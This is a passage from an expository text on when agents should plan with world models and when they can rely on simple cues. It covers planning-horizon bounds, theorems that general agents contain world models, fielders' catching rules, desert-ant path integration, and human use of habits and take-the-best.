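With L = 10, this is 10 steps for n = 8,000 and 20 steps for n = 32,000. An agent with a quarter of the data has about twice the estimation error, so it should plan half as far ahead. The horizon never needs to exceed Hₑ, because at that point there is no loss from planning too few steps ahead.

The bound covers the worst case, so the trend it predicts, that the best horizon grows with the amount of data, is more useful than its exact numbers. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) applied it in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to random environments with ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99. The full horizon minimised the bound only when n was above 900,000, far more trials than such a small environment should need. In simulations of the same kind of environment, both groups found the predicted trend even when the agents had only 5 to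 50 short runs of data.

The bound also doesn't account for what the agent knew before it collected any data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) combined the agent's counts with an accurate prior estimate of the dynamics, and the best horizon grew longer as the prior got more weight. An agent's model may also be more accurate in some states than in others, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes a separate horizon for each state, based on the model error that can accumulate around it.

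### Why a shorter horizon protects the agent

The number of policies in the bound explains part of the protection. When γ = 0, the planner maximizes only the immediate reward. If no two actions tie, exactly one policy is optimal whatever the dynamics are, so errors in the estimated dynamics cannot change the agent's choice. Jiang and colleagues proved that raising γ can only add to the set of policies that are optimal under some dynamics. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, provided the best immediate reward is not the same in every state. With ten states and two actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

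The proof that the set only grows relies on slowing the dynamics. If a policy is best for some dynamics when the planner has a short horizon, it is also best for a planner with a longer horizon under modified dynamics, where each step has a certain probability of changing nothing. Every consequence then takes longer to arrive, so the planner with the longer horizon faces the same comparisons and chooses the same policy.

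A larger set of candidate policies gives the planner more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Arumugam and colleagues call this planner overfitting. On the walker's map, routes over the missing footbridge are short because the bridge saves a long detour. She is therefore more likely to choose a route that uses the bridge if she picks the shortest one on the map than if she picks one at random.

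A short horizon is only one way to narrow the choice. Arumugam and colleagues proved a more general result that applies to any restricted set of policies, including a set of simple rules. Let π be the best policy of all, ρ the best in the restricted set, and ρ̂ the one in the restricted set that looks best according to the model. The agent uses ρ̂, and its loss in the real environment is

V(π) − V(ρ̂) = [V(π) − V(ρ)] + [V(ρ) − V(ρ̂)]

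where V is a policy's real value. The first bracket is the cost of the restriction. The second is at most twice the model's largest error about any policy in the restricted set, because ρ̂ can overtake ρ only if the model overrates ρ̂, underrates ρ, or both.

Suppose a model misjudges some complicated plans by up to 10 points but every simple rule by at most 1 point. An agent that considers all plans may lose up to 20 points compared with the best plan. An agent that considers only simple rules may lose up to 2 points plus the gap between the best rule and the best plan, so it has the better guarantee whenever that gap is below 18. This is the bias-variance tradeoff applied to policies instead of predictions. The advantage disappears if the model is as wrong about simple rules as it is about complicated plans.

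Short horizons also fail when the important rewards are far away. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 10 after 20 steps. With discount factor γ, the second is worth 10γ²⁰, which is less than 1 for any γ below about 0.89, so the planner takes the small reward even if its model is perfect. Jiang, Singh and Tewari showed in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that features of the rewards and the dynamics can limit this kind of loss when the model is accurate.

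A good local cue can make up for much of what an agent loses by planning only a short way ahead. For example, a walker who follows a signpost can plan one step at a time and still make choices that suit the longer route, because whoever put up the sign already looked ahead.

### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

These results concern an agent with one task and one set of rewards. An agent that must pursue many different goals, including new ones, cannot count on having guidance for each. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to pursue such a range of goals well enough must have an accurate world model, whether or not anyone built one into it.

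The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns a single action, with no randomness. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n such sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

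The agent can be imperfect. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot succeeds at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that an analyst who can query the policy can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

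√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), goals of depth 51 give √(0.5/50) = 0.1, and goals of depth 201 give √(0.5/200) = 0.05.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0 | 0.01 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must know the dynamics well if its guarantee extends to very deep goals. The formula also limits what an agent with a poor model can do. Suppose P is 0.5 but the estimate from the agent's policy is 0.7, an error of 0.2. With δ = 0, the bound on the error falls below 0.2 at depth 14, so this agent cannot be optimal for every goal of that depth.

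### Reading a model from an agent's bets

The proof treats the agent as a bettor. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often the walker crosses a certain ford with dry feet. The analyst gives her a goal that she can meet in either of two ways. She can raise her left hand first and then cross with dry feet at most k times in ten attempts, or raise her right hand first and then cross with dry feet more than k times in ten. She can always return to the ford for another attempt, because every state is reachable from every other. The analyst needs only her first action, which shows which result she is betting on.

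Suppose the true chance of dry feet is 0.7, and the agent must bet on whether ten attempts will bring at most k successes or more than k. The chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so when k = 6 the agent should bet on more than six. The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so when k = 7 it should bet on at most seven. The analyst raises k from 0 until the bet changes, which happens here at k = 7, and estimates the chance as 7/10, or 0.7. If the true chance were 0.6, a good agent would change its bet at k = 6.

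An agent with a positive failure rate may sometimes take the worse bet. With δ = 0.5, it may choose a bet that has at least half the chance of the better one. If the true chance is 0.7, it could switch bets anywhere from 6 to 8 successes in ten attempts, which would put the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. More attempts narrow this range because the share of successes varies less in a longer series. Each attempt has two sub-goals, reaching the ford and getting the right result, and the opening action adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. With P = 0.5, the share of successes in 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the table.

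The proof needs only a small selection of goals for each transition, but they are unusual. For example, the walker would have to decide whether seven dry crossings in ten are more likely than eight, and no signpost would help with that. An agent could be excellent at ordinary journeys and poor at these choices. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about its model, because the theorem's definition of a general agent requires more than doing well on many everyday tasks.

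The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often cited for the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem only shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller's policy is deterministic. A controller that takes the same action in every state also has a deterministic policy, but nobody could use that policy to predict the environment. The bets give a stronger result because the analyst can recover numbers from them and compare those numbers with the true probabilities.

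### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then queried each agent with goals of up to depth 600 and estimated the transition probabilities from its choices.

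For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same depths. The estimates hardly improved beyond depth 100. The agents' limited experience probably accounts for most of the remaining error. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, which gives a standard error of 0.04 when estimating a probability of 0.2.

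Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, which made its worst-case failure rate δ = 1. The theorem gives no useful bound at that rate, but the estimates were still accurate when the agents did well on average. The procedure can therefore work outside the conditions of the proof.

But these agents were model-based, meaning that each had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The analyst recovered those models without looking inside the agents. The test does not show that a model-free agent would acquire a world model in training. The theorem implies that a sufficiently competent model-free agent must have one, but not that any particular training method will produce such an agent.

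### Agents that care only about the next step

The bound is useless at depth 1, because n − 1 is zero. A better proof would not fix this, because agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, such as being in one of certain states after the next action, can do without a world model. Richens and colleagues showed in a second theorem that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy need not reveal anything about any transition probability.

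To act optimally, the agent needs only a table of the best action for each state and each set of target states. If all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is equally good and any table is optimal, whatever the chance of reaching a given state. An analyst who sees only the table therefore cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for that chance.

The table does contain some knowledge. If the agent is optimal and takes the left path to reach the river, the left path is at least as likely to lead there as the right one. This ranks the two probabilities but doesn't give their values. A local cue such as a signpost provides the same kind of knowledge. It shows which path is better, but not how much better or how likely the walker is to arrive.

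The second theorem therefore supports part of the case for local cues. If reliable cues reduce a long journey to a series of next-step choices, an agent can complete it without knowing the transition probabilities. The first theorem does not contradict this, because a walker who follows signs to one village has a single goal rather than a family of goals. Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, but it conflicts with that claim only for agents with wide and deep enough competence.

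The second theorem covers agents that are optimal for immediate goals. It does not show that following local cues is enough for long tasks, because such an agent can still walk into a dead end. It also does not show that these agents lack world models. An agent may know the dynamics in detail without revealing it when it pursues only immediate goals.

### Knowledge that the agent may not use

In the first theorem, Richens and colleagues prove only that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, and they warn against concluding that the agent plans. An engineer could compute the best action for every goal and history, store the results in a table and give the table to a robot. The robot's policy would be reactive, because it would only look up actions that the engineer had planned. An analyst could still recover the transition probabilities from the robot's choices.

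Richens and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that there is no model-free route to general agents. Engineers could still train such an agent without building an explicit model, but if they succeeded, its policy would contain one. So even if they learn the dynamics indirectly, they can't avoid the difficulty of learning them.

The policy may also omit rare events. Suppose a footbridge gives way under one walker in 100. Over 25 crossings, the most likely result is that it never gives way (probability 0.78). An optimal agent will bet on that result, as it would if the bridge were safe. Its bets can distinguish the two bridges only at 69 or more crossings, or depth 139, when the chance of no collapse falls below one half. The table above shows the same limit, since an error of 0.02 is twice the true probability of 0.01. An agent can therefore meet a demanding standard of competence without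 knowing about a rare danger, which matters if the danger is fatal.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem for agents with mistaken models. If an agent's choices are close to the best ones according to its own model, the same queries recover that model, even if it is wrong. An analyst could then find a planner's mistaken expectations before it acts on them. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model and follows it fairly consistently, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

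### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random between actions, and few can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the first theorem to both cases.

An agent that knows nothing about P can toss a fair coin between the two bets and still have at least half the success rate of an agent that takes the better one. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Such an agent must put more than half its probability on the better bet whenever the two differ enough, and the analyst looks for the value of k where its preference changes. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 51, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10, and with δ = 0.4 it rises to about 0.28. An agent that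 randomises and meets this requirement can therefore know less about its environment, but it must still learn something about it.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states and have no time limit, and an agent that moves at random will eventually visit every state and make as many attempts at the ford as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its opening bet, and it could achieve the goal without being able to tell that it had.

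Cifuentes points out that the result depends on how the goals are worded. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing the dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. So the extension does not show that an agent with poor senses must know where it is or have a model good enough to navigate.

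Cifuentes also partly addresses the worry about unusual goals. The original bets combine many possible sequences, since seven successes in ten attempts can occur in 120 different orders. The new bets compare only two sequences, such as one success and a run of q failures. If P = 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) but more likely than four (0.7⁴ = 0.24). An optimal agent therefore switches its bet from the failures to the success between q = 3 and q = 4, which places P between 0.28 and 0.32. If the agent does not randomise, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than with the original bets. The agent needs less generality than the original theorem assumed, but it must still be good at comparing the odds of long runs.

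### When the environment changes

All of these results assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers environments that change. It proves that an agent which keeps its losses within a bound across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which things in the environment influence which others. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Researchers already knew the converse, that a causal model is sufficient for finding good policies after such changes.

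Suppose a red flag flies beside a ford whenever the river is too high to cross. In one valley, a farmer looks at the river and raises the flag as a warning. In another, a mill worker sees the flag go up and opens a sluice, which floods the ford. A walker who records only the flag and the water will make the same notes in both valleys. Those notes are enough to plan any journey as long as nothing changes.

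Then a child takes the flag down and hides it. In the farmer's valley the river still rises, so the missing flag is no longer a sign of safety. In the mill worker's valley the sluice stays shut and the ford remains passable. A walker who chooses well in both valleys must act differently in each, so her choices show that she knows whether the river controls the flag or the reverse.

Richens and colleagues use the same kind of case to compare the two theorems. When two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities can be identical whichever one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing the causal direction, but it may need to know it if the environment changes. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

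This is a particular risk for an agent that relies on local cues. It can measure a cue's validity from past cases without knowing why the cue works, but the measurement holds only while whatever produces the cue stays the same. After a change, an agent without that causal knowledge has to learn from new outcomes. Richens and colleagues expect some such learning to be necessary wherever an agent cannot acquire an accurate model in advance. The agent can learn only as fast as it can act and see the results. In the farmer's valley, the walker might have to find the ford flooded several times before she stopped relying on the flag.

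## Experiments with people and animals

Psychologists have studied how fielders chase high balls to find out whether people predict where a moving object will go or react to what they see. A fielder has only one attempt at each ball, lasting three or four seconds, and can't learn from a mistake and try the same ball again.

Early in a ball's flight, a fielder has little information for predicting where it will land. In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) calculated the flights of three balls launched at 45° towards a fielder 45 m away, at about 22, 24 and 26 m/s. The balls land 5 m in front of him, at his position and 5 m behind him, but after 0.84 seconds their paths have hardly separated. Air resistance, which can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%, makes the landing point even harder to predict. Yet by that time, the skilled fielders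 McLeod and Dienes filmed had set off in the right direction for 74% of their catches.

### Keeping the ball rising at a steady rate

In 1968 Seville Chapman described a cue that a fielder could use to decide which way to run. Let α be the angle of the fielder's gaze above the horizontal, y the ball's height above eye level and d its horizontal distance from the fielder, so that tan α = y/d. Suppose a ball moves forward at 10 m/s without air resistance and lands after four seconds, 40 m away. The table gives tan α for three fielders who stand still and one who runs.

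| Time | Ball's height | Standing at 40 m | Standing at 50 m | Standing at 35 m | Running in from 50 m at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

For the fielder standing at the landing point, tan α rises by 0.5 every second. For a fielder standing at 50 m, the rise slows, which means the ball will drop in front of him. For one at 35 m, it speeds up, which means the ball will go over his head. The running fielder sees a steady rise of 0.4 every second and reaches the landing point when the ball does.

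Psychologists call the corresponding rule optical acceleration cancellation. The fielder runs so that tan α rises at a constant rate. When running forwards, he speeds up if tan α starts rising more slowly and slows down if it starts rising faster. When running backwards, he does the opposite.

The rule works because of simple geometry. If the fielder keeps tan α equal to ct, where t is the time since launch and c is a constant, then d = y/(ct). When the ball comes down to eye level, y is zero, so d is zero too, and the fielder is where the ball is. This argument does not depend on gravity, air resistance or the landing point. Chapman assumed a parabolic flight and a constant running speed, but McLeod and Dienes point out that the rule works without either assumption. It works only if the ball keeps moving towards the fielder and he can run fast enough.

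Gerd Gigerenzer popularised a simpler version, the gaze heuristic, in which the fielder looks at the ball, starts running and keeps the angle of gaze constant. McLeod and Dienes had already examined this strategy and found it inefficient over the ball's whole flight. While the ball is still climbing, a fielder who holds the angle constant has to back away, even if the ball is going to land in front of him. The rule makes more sense once the ball is coming down.

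### What fielders do

McLeod and Dienes tested the rule on six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional-level cricketer. A bowling machine 45 m away fired about 50 balls at each man, and the balls landed up to about 10 m in front of him or behind him. The catchers' running speeds followed no common pattern. The men accelerated all the way on long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones. The acceleration of tan α nevertheless stayed close to zero. It differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches.

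The fielders were also still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a second experiment, the machine fired some balls more steeply, so that they landed in about the same area after four seconds instead of three. The fielders ran more slowly for these balls and arrived at the same time as the ball, although a fielder who knew the landing point could have run there and waited.

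This suggests that fielders do not know where the ball will land, but McLeod and Dienes did not test this directly. A fielder who predicted the landing point might also run slowly to save effort. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need ball flights for which prediction and the rule lead to different running paths.

In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) gave 12 baseball and softball players head-mounted displays and sent some simulated balls along physically impossible paths. According to Brown University (2010), where the team did the work, the players moved as optical acceleration cancellation predicts. Their movements fit neither a forecast from an internal model of physics nor a rival rule, the linear optical trajectory, which has the fielder run so that the ball's image appears to move in a straight line.

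One objection is that people may not see the acceleration well enough to use it. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets argued in 2002 that the acceleration is usually too small for catchers to perceive when they start to run. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* replied in 2012 that their calculation had left out air resistance, and that including it considerably weakened the argument.

The rule also doesn't explain all of a fielder's decisions. McLeod, Reed and Dienes note that fielders use one strategy to get within reach of the ball and another to move their hands to it. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball. In one of McLeod and Dienes's trials, a fielder started too slowly and kept accelerating backwards until the ball passed over his head. He could use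 the rule to tell that he needed to run faster, but not that he would be too late.

### Pop-ups and altered gravity

Professional baseball players often stagger about under pop-ups, balls hit almost straight up over the infield. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, attribute this to the ball's spin. A bat that strikes well below the centre of the ball gives it strong backspin, which creates a force at right angles to its path, called the Magnus force. This force slows the ball's horizontal motion on the way up and speeds it up on the way down. The ball can stop moving forwards near the top of its flight or even fly in a loop, so it does not move steadily towards the fielder, as the fielder's rule for catching requires.

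McBeath and colleagues simulated a fielder using the rule to chase three such balls. One ball made him run in too far and then lurch backwards in the final second. Another sent him back, then forwards, then back again. The third looped between the catcher and the pitcher, but he reached it fairly smoothly. Former major-league players said this matched their experience, although McBeath and colleagues did not measure anyone's running path. They suggest that players learn the rule as children, on low pop-ups that fly in almost a parabola, and later apply it to balls that fly differently.

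An experiment with altered gravity favours prediction. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tested 12 people in virtual reality, with gravity at its normal strength or 10% weaker or stronger, and left one person out of the analysis. Its predictive model estimates the remaining flight time from the ball's apparent size and motion, its known physical size and the strength of gravity. The estimate is inversely proportional to gravity, so a person who assumes normal gravity when it is 10% stronger will overestimate the remaining time by 10%.

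Under stronger gravity, participants ran on paths that bent further away from the ball, while the rule predicted a shift towards it. The predictive model fitted best if participants gave normal gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity a weight of 0.81. With gravity 10% stronger, these weights make the flight-time estimate only about 2% too long. The ball was invisible for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. Their timing errors fitted a weight of about 0.5 for normal gravity, so they seem to have relied more on their expectations when they could not see the ball.

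Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment is good evidence that people can use knowledge of gravity while running, but the task encouraged them to predict. The researchers asked participants to head for the place where they thought the ball would land, gave them no feedback and made every ball land 3 m from where they started. At normal gravity, the predictive model and the rule led to almost identical paths, which explains how Fink and colleagues could find support for the rule without ruling out the newer model.

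### When planning looks like a rule

In the 1954 World Series, the outfielder Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. He could not have kept tan α rising steadily while looking away. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) describes an argument by Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait.

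*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) accounts for both kinds of catch with one simulated agent. The agent has a model of the ball's flight and a belief state over the positions and speeds of the ball and itself. It sees the ball clearly only when looking at it, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. It uses model predictive control, replanning at every step to reach the ball with little effort and little uncertainty.

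In one simulation, the ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the agent started about 6 m from the landing point. The best plan was to watch the ball throughout. The agent's path then fitted four catching rules from the literature, including a steady rise in tan α, although nobody had programmed any of them. When the ball was going too far over the agent's head for it to catch while running backwards, the best plan was to turn away, sprint and look round later, which none of the rules described.

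Belousov and colleagues identify three conditions that decide which behaviour is best:

- **Time to watch.** If the agent can keep the ball in view and still arrive in time, it does so, and its path follows the rules. If it has to turn away to run fast enough, it needs a prediction.
- **Reaction delay.** An outfielder with three seconds can ignore a delay of 0.2 seconds. The catcher behind the batter may have only a fraction of a second, so by the time he reacts to what he sees, it is out of date.
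- **Noise.** Prediction pays when the ball's flight is regular compared with how accurately the agent can see it. When the flight is irregular, the agent does better to look often.

With a long delay and a reliable model, the simulated agent turned towards the predicted landing point and ran. With a short delay and an unreliable model, it kept looking back at the ball, or watched the ball continuously if the agent started close enough. It missed the ball when the delay was long and the flight irregular.

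The simulation shows that following the rule is close to the best an agent with a good model could do in ordinary conditions, which may be why fielders can rely on it. A planner with a world model can run the same path as a fielder who only follows the rule, so neither the path nor the simulation shows whether a fielder has a world model and plans with it.

### Wrong models and noisy eyes

In that simulation, the ball followed a parabola with random disturbances, as the agent's model assumed. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when such a model is wrong. It compared controllers that estimate the ball's position and speed and predict its landing point with controllers that follow versions of Chapman's rule. One of the predictive controllers was Belousov and colleagues' planner. When the flight was parabolic and sensing was perfect, the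 best controllers of both kinds brought the agent almost exactly to where the ball landed.

When Höfer and colleagues added air resistance that the predictive controllers did not account for, the controllers mispredicted how far the ball would go and ended up in the wrong place. The rule-following controllers were hardly affected. The equation d = y/(ct) shows why. If air resistance holds the ball back by 3 m at some moment, the fielder's required position also moves by 3 m, so the resistance never has to be calculated.

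Strong random noise in the ball's flight and in the agent's vision and movements had the opposite effect, making the rule-following controllers much worse and the planner barely worse. A rule-follower has to measure how fast an angle is changing, and comparing readings taken close together magnifies their errors. If each reading of tan α is off by about 0.01 and the agent takes 60 readings a second, the rate calculated from two successive readings is off by about 0.85 per second, more than the true rate in the table. Averaging many readings reduces the error but inevitably adds some delay. A predictive controller can use its model of the flight to filter out noise if the model is right.

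The rule also depends on a suitable value of c. In one of Höfer and colleagues' simulations, an agent with a value about 10% too low ran away from the ball for 0.8 seconds before turning round. It still caught the ball, but an agent with less time would have missed. When the simulation combined every disturbance at full strength, both kinds of controller did about equally badly.

The rule is therefore the better choice when the model is always wrong in the same direction, and the model is better when the senses are unreliable. The rule suits real fielders because they see well but can't measure a ball's air resistance.

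### How desert ants find their way home

A desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* often has to find a nest entrance that it can see only from a short distance. As it travels, it keeps a running estimate of the nest's direction and distance, which biologists call path integration. It takes its direction from the sky and measures distance by its steps. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, describe an ant that wandered for nearly 600 m in search of food and then ran about 140 m almost straight home.

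Moving the ant shows that it follows this estimate. If an experimenter picks up an ant at a feeder 10 m south of its nest and releases it on unfamiliar ground, it runs about 10 m north and searches there for its nest, even though the nest is elsewhere.

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The ant odometer*, made ants misjudge distance by changing the length of their legs. They let ants walk 10 m to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and shortened others' to stumps. On the way back, normal ants began searching for the nest after 10.2 m, ants on stilts after 15.3 m and ants on stumps after 5.75 m. When the altered ants later walked both ways on their new legs, both groups judged the distance about correctly, because any error in step length was the same in both directions.

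Small errors accumulate over a journey. An ant that is 3° off course for 100 m misses the nest by about 5 m. Müller and Wehner also found that ants make systematic errors after outward journeys with a sharp turn, and they reproduced these errors with a calculation that only approximates the sum of the ant's movements. The ant therefore needs a way to recover when the nest is not where it expects.

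A desert ant that has no helpful cue to its nest's location searches for it. *Searching behaviour of desert ants, genus Cataglyphis* (Wehner and Srinivasan, 1981) describes ants running in loops that grew larger but kept returning to the place where the nest should have been. After an hour, an ant had covered about 10,000 m², and its search was still centred on that place. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (Merkle, Knaden and Wehner, 2006) reports that ants searched more widely after longer foraging trips, when their estimates of the nest's position were less accurate.

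An ant that remembers landmarks along its route can use them to head home even if its running estimate of its position is wrong. But the landmarks do not necessarily correct the estimate. Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Ant navigation*, found that ants reset the estimate to zero only when they entered the nest.

If landmarks and the running estimate point in different directions, an ant could follow one or compromise. For small disagreements, the most accurate compromise weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. If the estimate is usually off by 10° and the landmarks by 20°, the weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so the estimate should get 80% of the total weight. Wystrach, Mangan and Webb tested this in *Optimal cue integration in ants* (2015) by letting ants run different distances and then making the two sources point in different directions.

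The estimate of direction is more certain when home is further away. An error of half a metre in the nest's position changes the direction home by about 27° from 1 m away, but by only about 3° from 10 m away. The ants gave the running estimate more weight as the estimated distance home grew, in close agreement with the formula. In a further experiment, however, they seemed to use that distance as a substitute for working out how certain they were. So an ant may combine its sources almost optimally by following a simple rule about when to trust each one.

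### Arbitration between habits and plans

People and rats face a similar choice between planning and habit. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) propose that the brain has both a planner and a model-free habit system, which stores how well each action has worked. Each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. In their model, the brain uses the less uncertain estimate for each action.

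The planner has the advantage early in learning because it can combine a few observations of what leads to what. The habit system needs many more trials because the effect of a reward spreads only gradually back to the actions that led to it. But planning adds errors at every step the planner looks ahead, and more experience does not remove them. If, for example, long training reduces the variance of the planner's estimate from 4 to 2 and the variance of the habit system's estimate from 9 to 1, the brain should plan at first and later act from habit.

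This matches a result with rats. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness. When the rats next had access to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less, while those that had earned 500 went on pressing. Long-trained rats can stay sensitive to such a change when the action is close to the reward. Daw and colleagues' model explains this too, since the planner then has fewer steps to simulate.

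The overtrained rats also show how arbitration can go wrong. Their habit was precise because they had so much experience, but they gained that experience before the pellets made them ill. Comparing uncertainties protects an agent only if each system's uncertainty rises when its knowledge goes out of date.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, used a brain scanner to look for arbitration in people. Participants made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens. Sometimes every colour was worth money, and sometimes only one was, which made planning more useful. Results were also more predictable in some blocks, where an action led to its usual result 90% of the time, than in others, where two results were equally likely.

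A model explained participants' choices better when it shifted control between the two systems according to how well each had recently predicted. Activity in two areas at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal and frontopolar cortex, varied with the reliability of the two systems. Communication between these areas and regions involved in habit also changed with the degree of planning, which suggests that the arbitrator works mainly by suppressing habits. But brain scans show only correlations, so they cannot establish that these areas do the arbitrating.

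Factors other than uncertainty also influence whether people act from habit. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people make similar two-step choices while remembering numbers. Their choices became more habitual, although the extra task had not made the world any less predictable. The result with rats has also been hard to repeat in people. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits.

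### Do people use take-the-best?

Take-the-best is a rule that chooses between options by the most valid cue that separates them. It can predict well, but that does not show that people use it. Testing whether they do is difficult because the rule often makes the same choice as a weighted sum of all the cues. The psychologist Arndt Bröder therefore gave people choices on which the strategies disagree and classified each person by the strategy that best fitted all their answers.

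In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "take-the-best" heuristic as a model of human probabilistic inference*, Bröder (2000) reports four experiments with 210 participants. The first experiment ruled out the claim that everyone uses take-the-best. He classified up to 28% of participants as using it in the second experiment and 53% in the third. The fourth showed that people were more likely to use it when they had to pay for information. An average over all participants would have hidden these differences and might have described a strategy that nobody used.

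In *Take the best or look at the rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003), participants paid for cues before choosing between shares. Some followed the rule and stopped once a cue separated the two companies, but many kept buying. They may have wanted reassurance, or they may not have trusted the cue's stated validity.

Having to remember the cues can also encourage people to use take-the-best. In *Take the best versus simultaneous feature matching*, Bröder and Schiffer (2003) had people memorise facts about suspects in an invented murder case and then judge which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. The effect of memory was stronger when people had learned the facts as words. Those who had learned them from pictures more often compared all the features at the same time, perhaps because a picture brings them to mind together.

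People also switch rules when another one brings better rewards. In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) gave participants feedback after each choice. Participants moved towards take-the-best when one cue outweighed the rest, and towards weighing all the cues when the lower cues could outweigh the top one. Rieskamp and Otto explain this as learning from rewards which strategy to use, rather than which single action to take. People can therefore pick a suitable rule without analysing the environment, but only after enough feedback.

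People are often slow to abandon a rule that has worked. In *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies*, Bröder and Schiffer (2006) let people find a good strategy in a simulated stock market, then changed the market so that a different strategy paid better. Most had adapted well to the first market, but many kept their old strategy in the second, even though feedback showed that it was costing them money.

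## Whether trained networks find simple rules, and what happens when cues change

Psychologists wrote down rules such as take-the-best before testing whether people used them. Another way to find out whether a rule suits an agent is to train a neural network on many small problems without giving it the rule. If the network learns to rely on one cue, or to weight all cues equally, that rule is a good solution to those problems under the limits of the training. The rule may stop working well if the cues change afterwards.

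### Learning how to learn

An engineer usually trains a network on one task by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In meta-learning, the engineer trains it on thousands of small tasks of the same kind, each with a different solution, so the network has to use the first few examples of each task to work out the rest. The engineer then stops changing the parameters, so the network can adapt to a new task only through its internal activity, which carries information from one example to the next.

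A walker who has visited a thousand valleys, each with its own colours for marking paths, needs only a few junctions to learn the colours in the next one, because she knows that colours matter and that they differ between valleys. That knowledge will not help her in a valley where people mark the paths with piles of stones.

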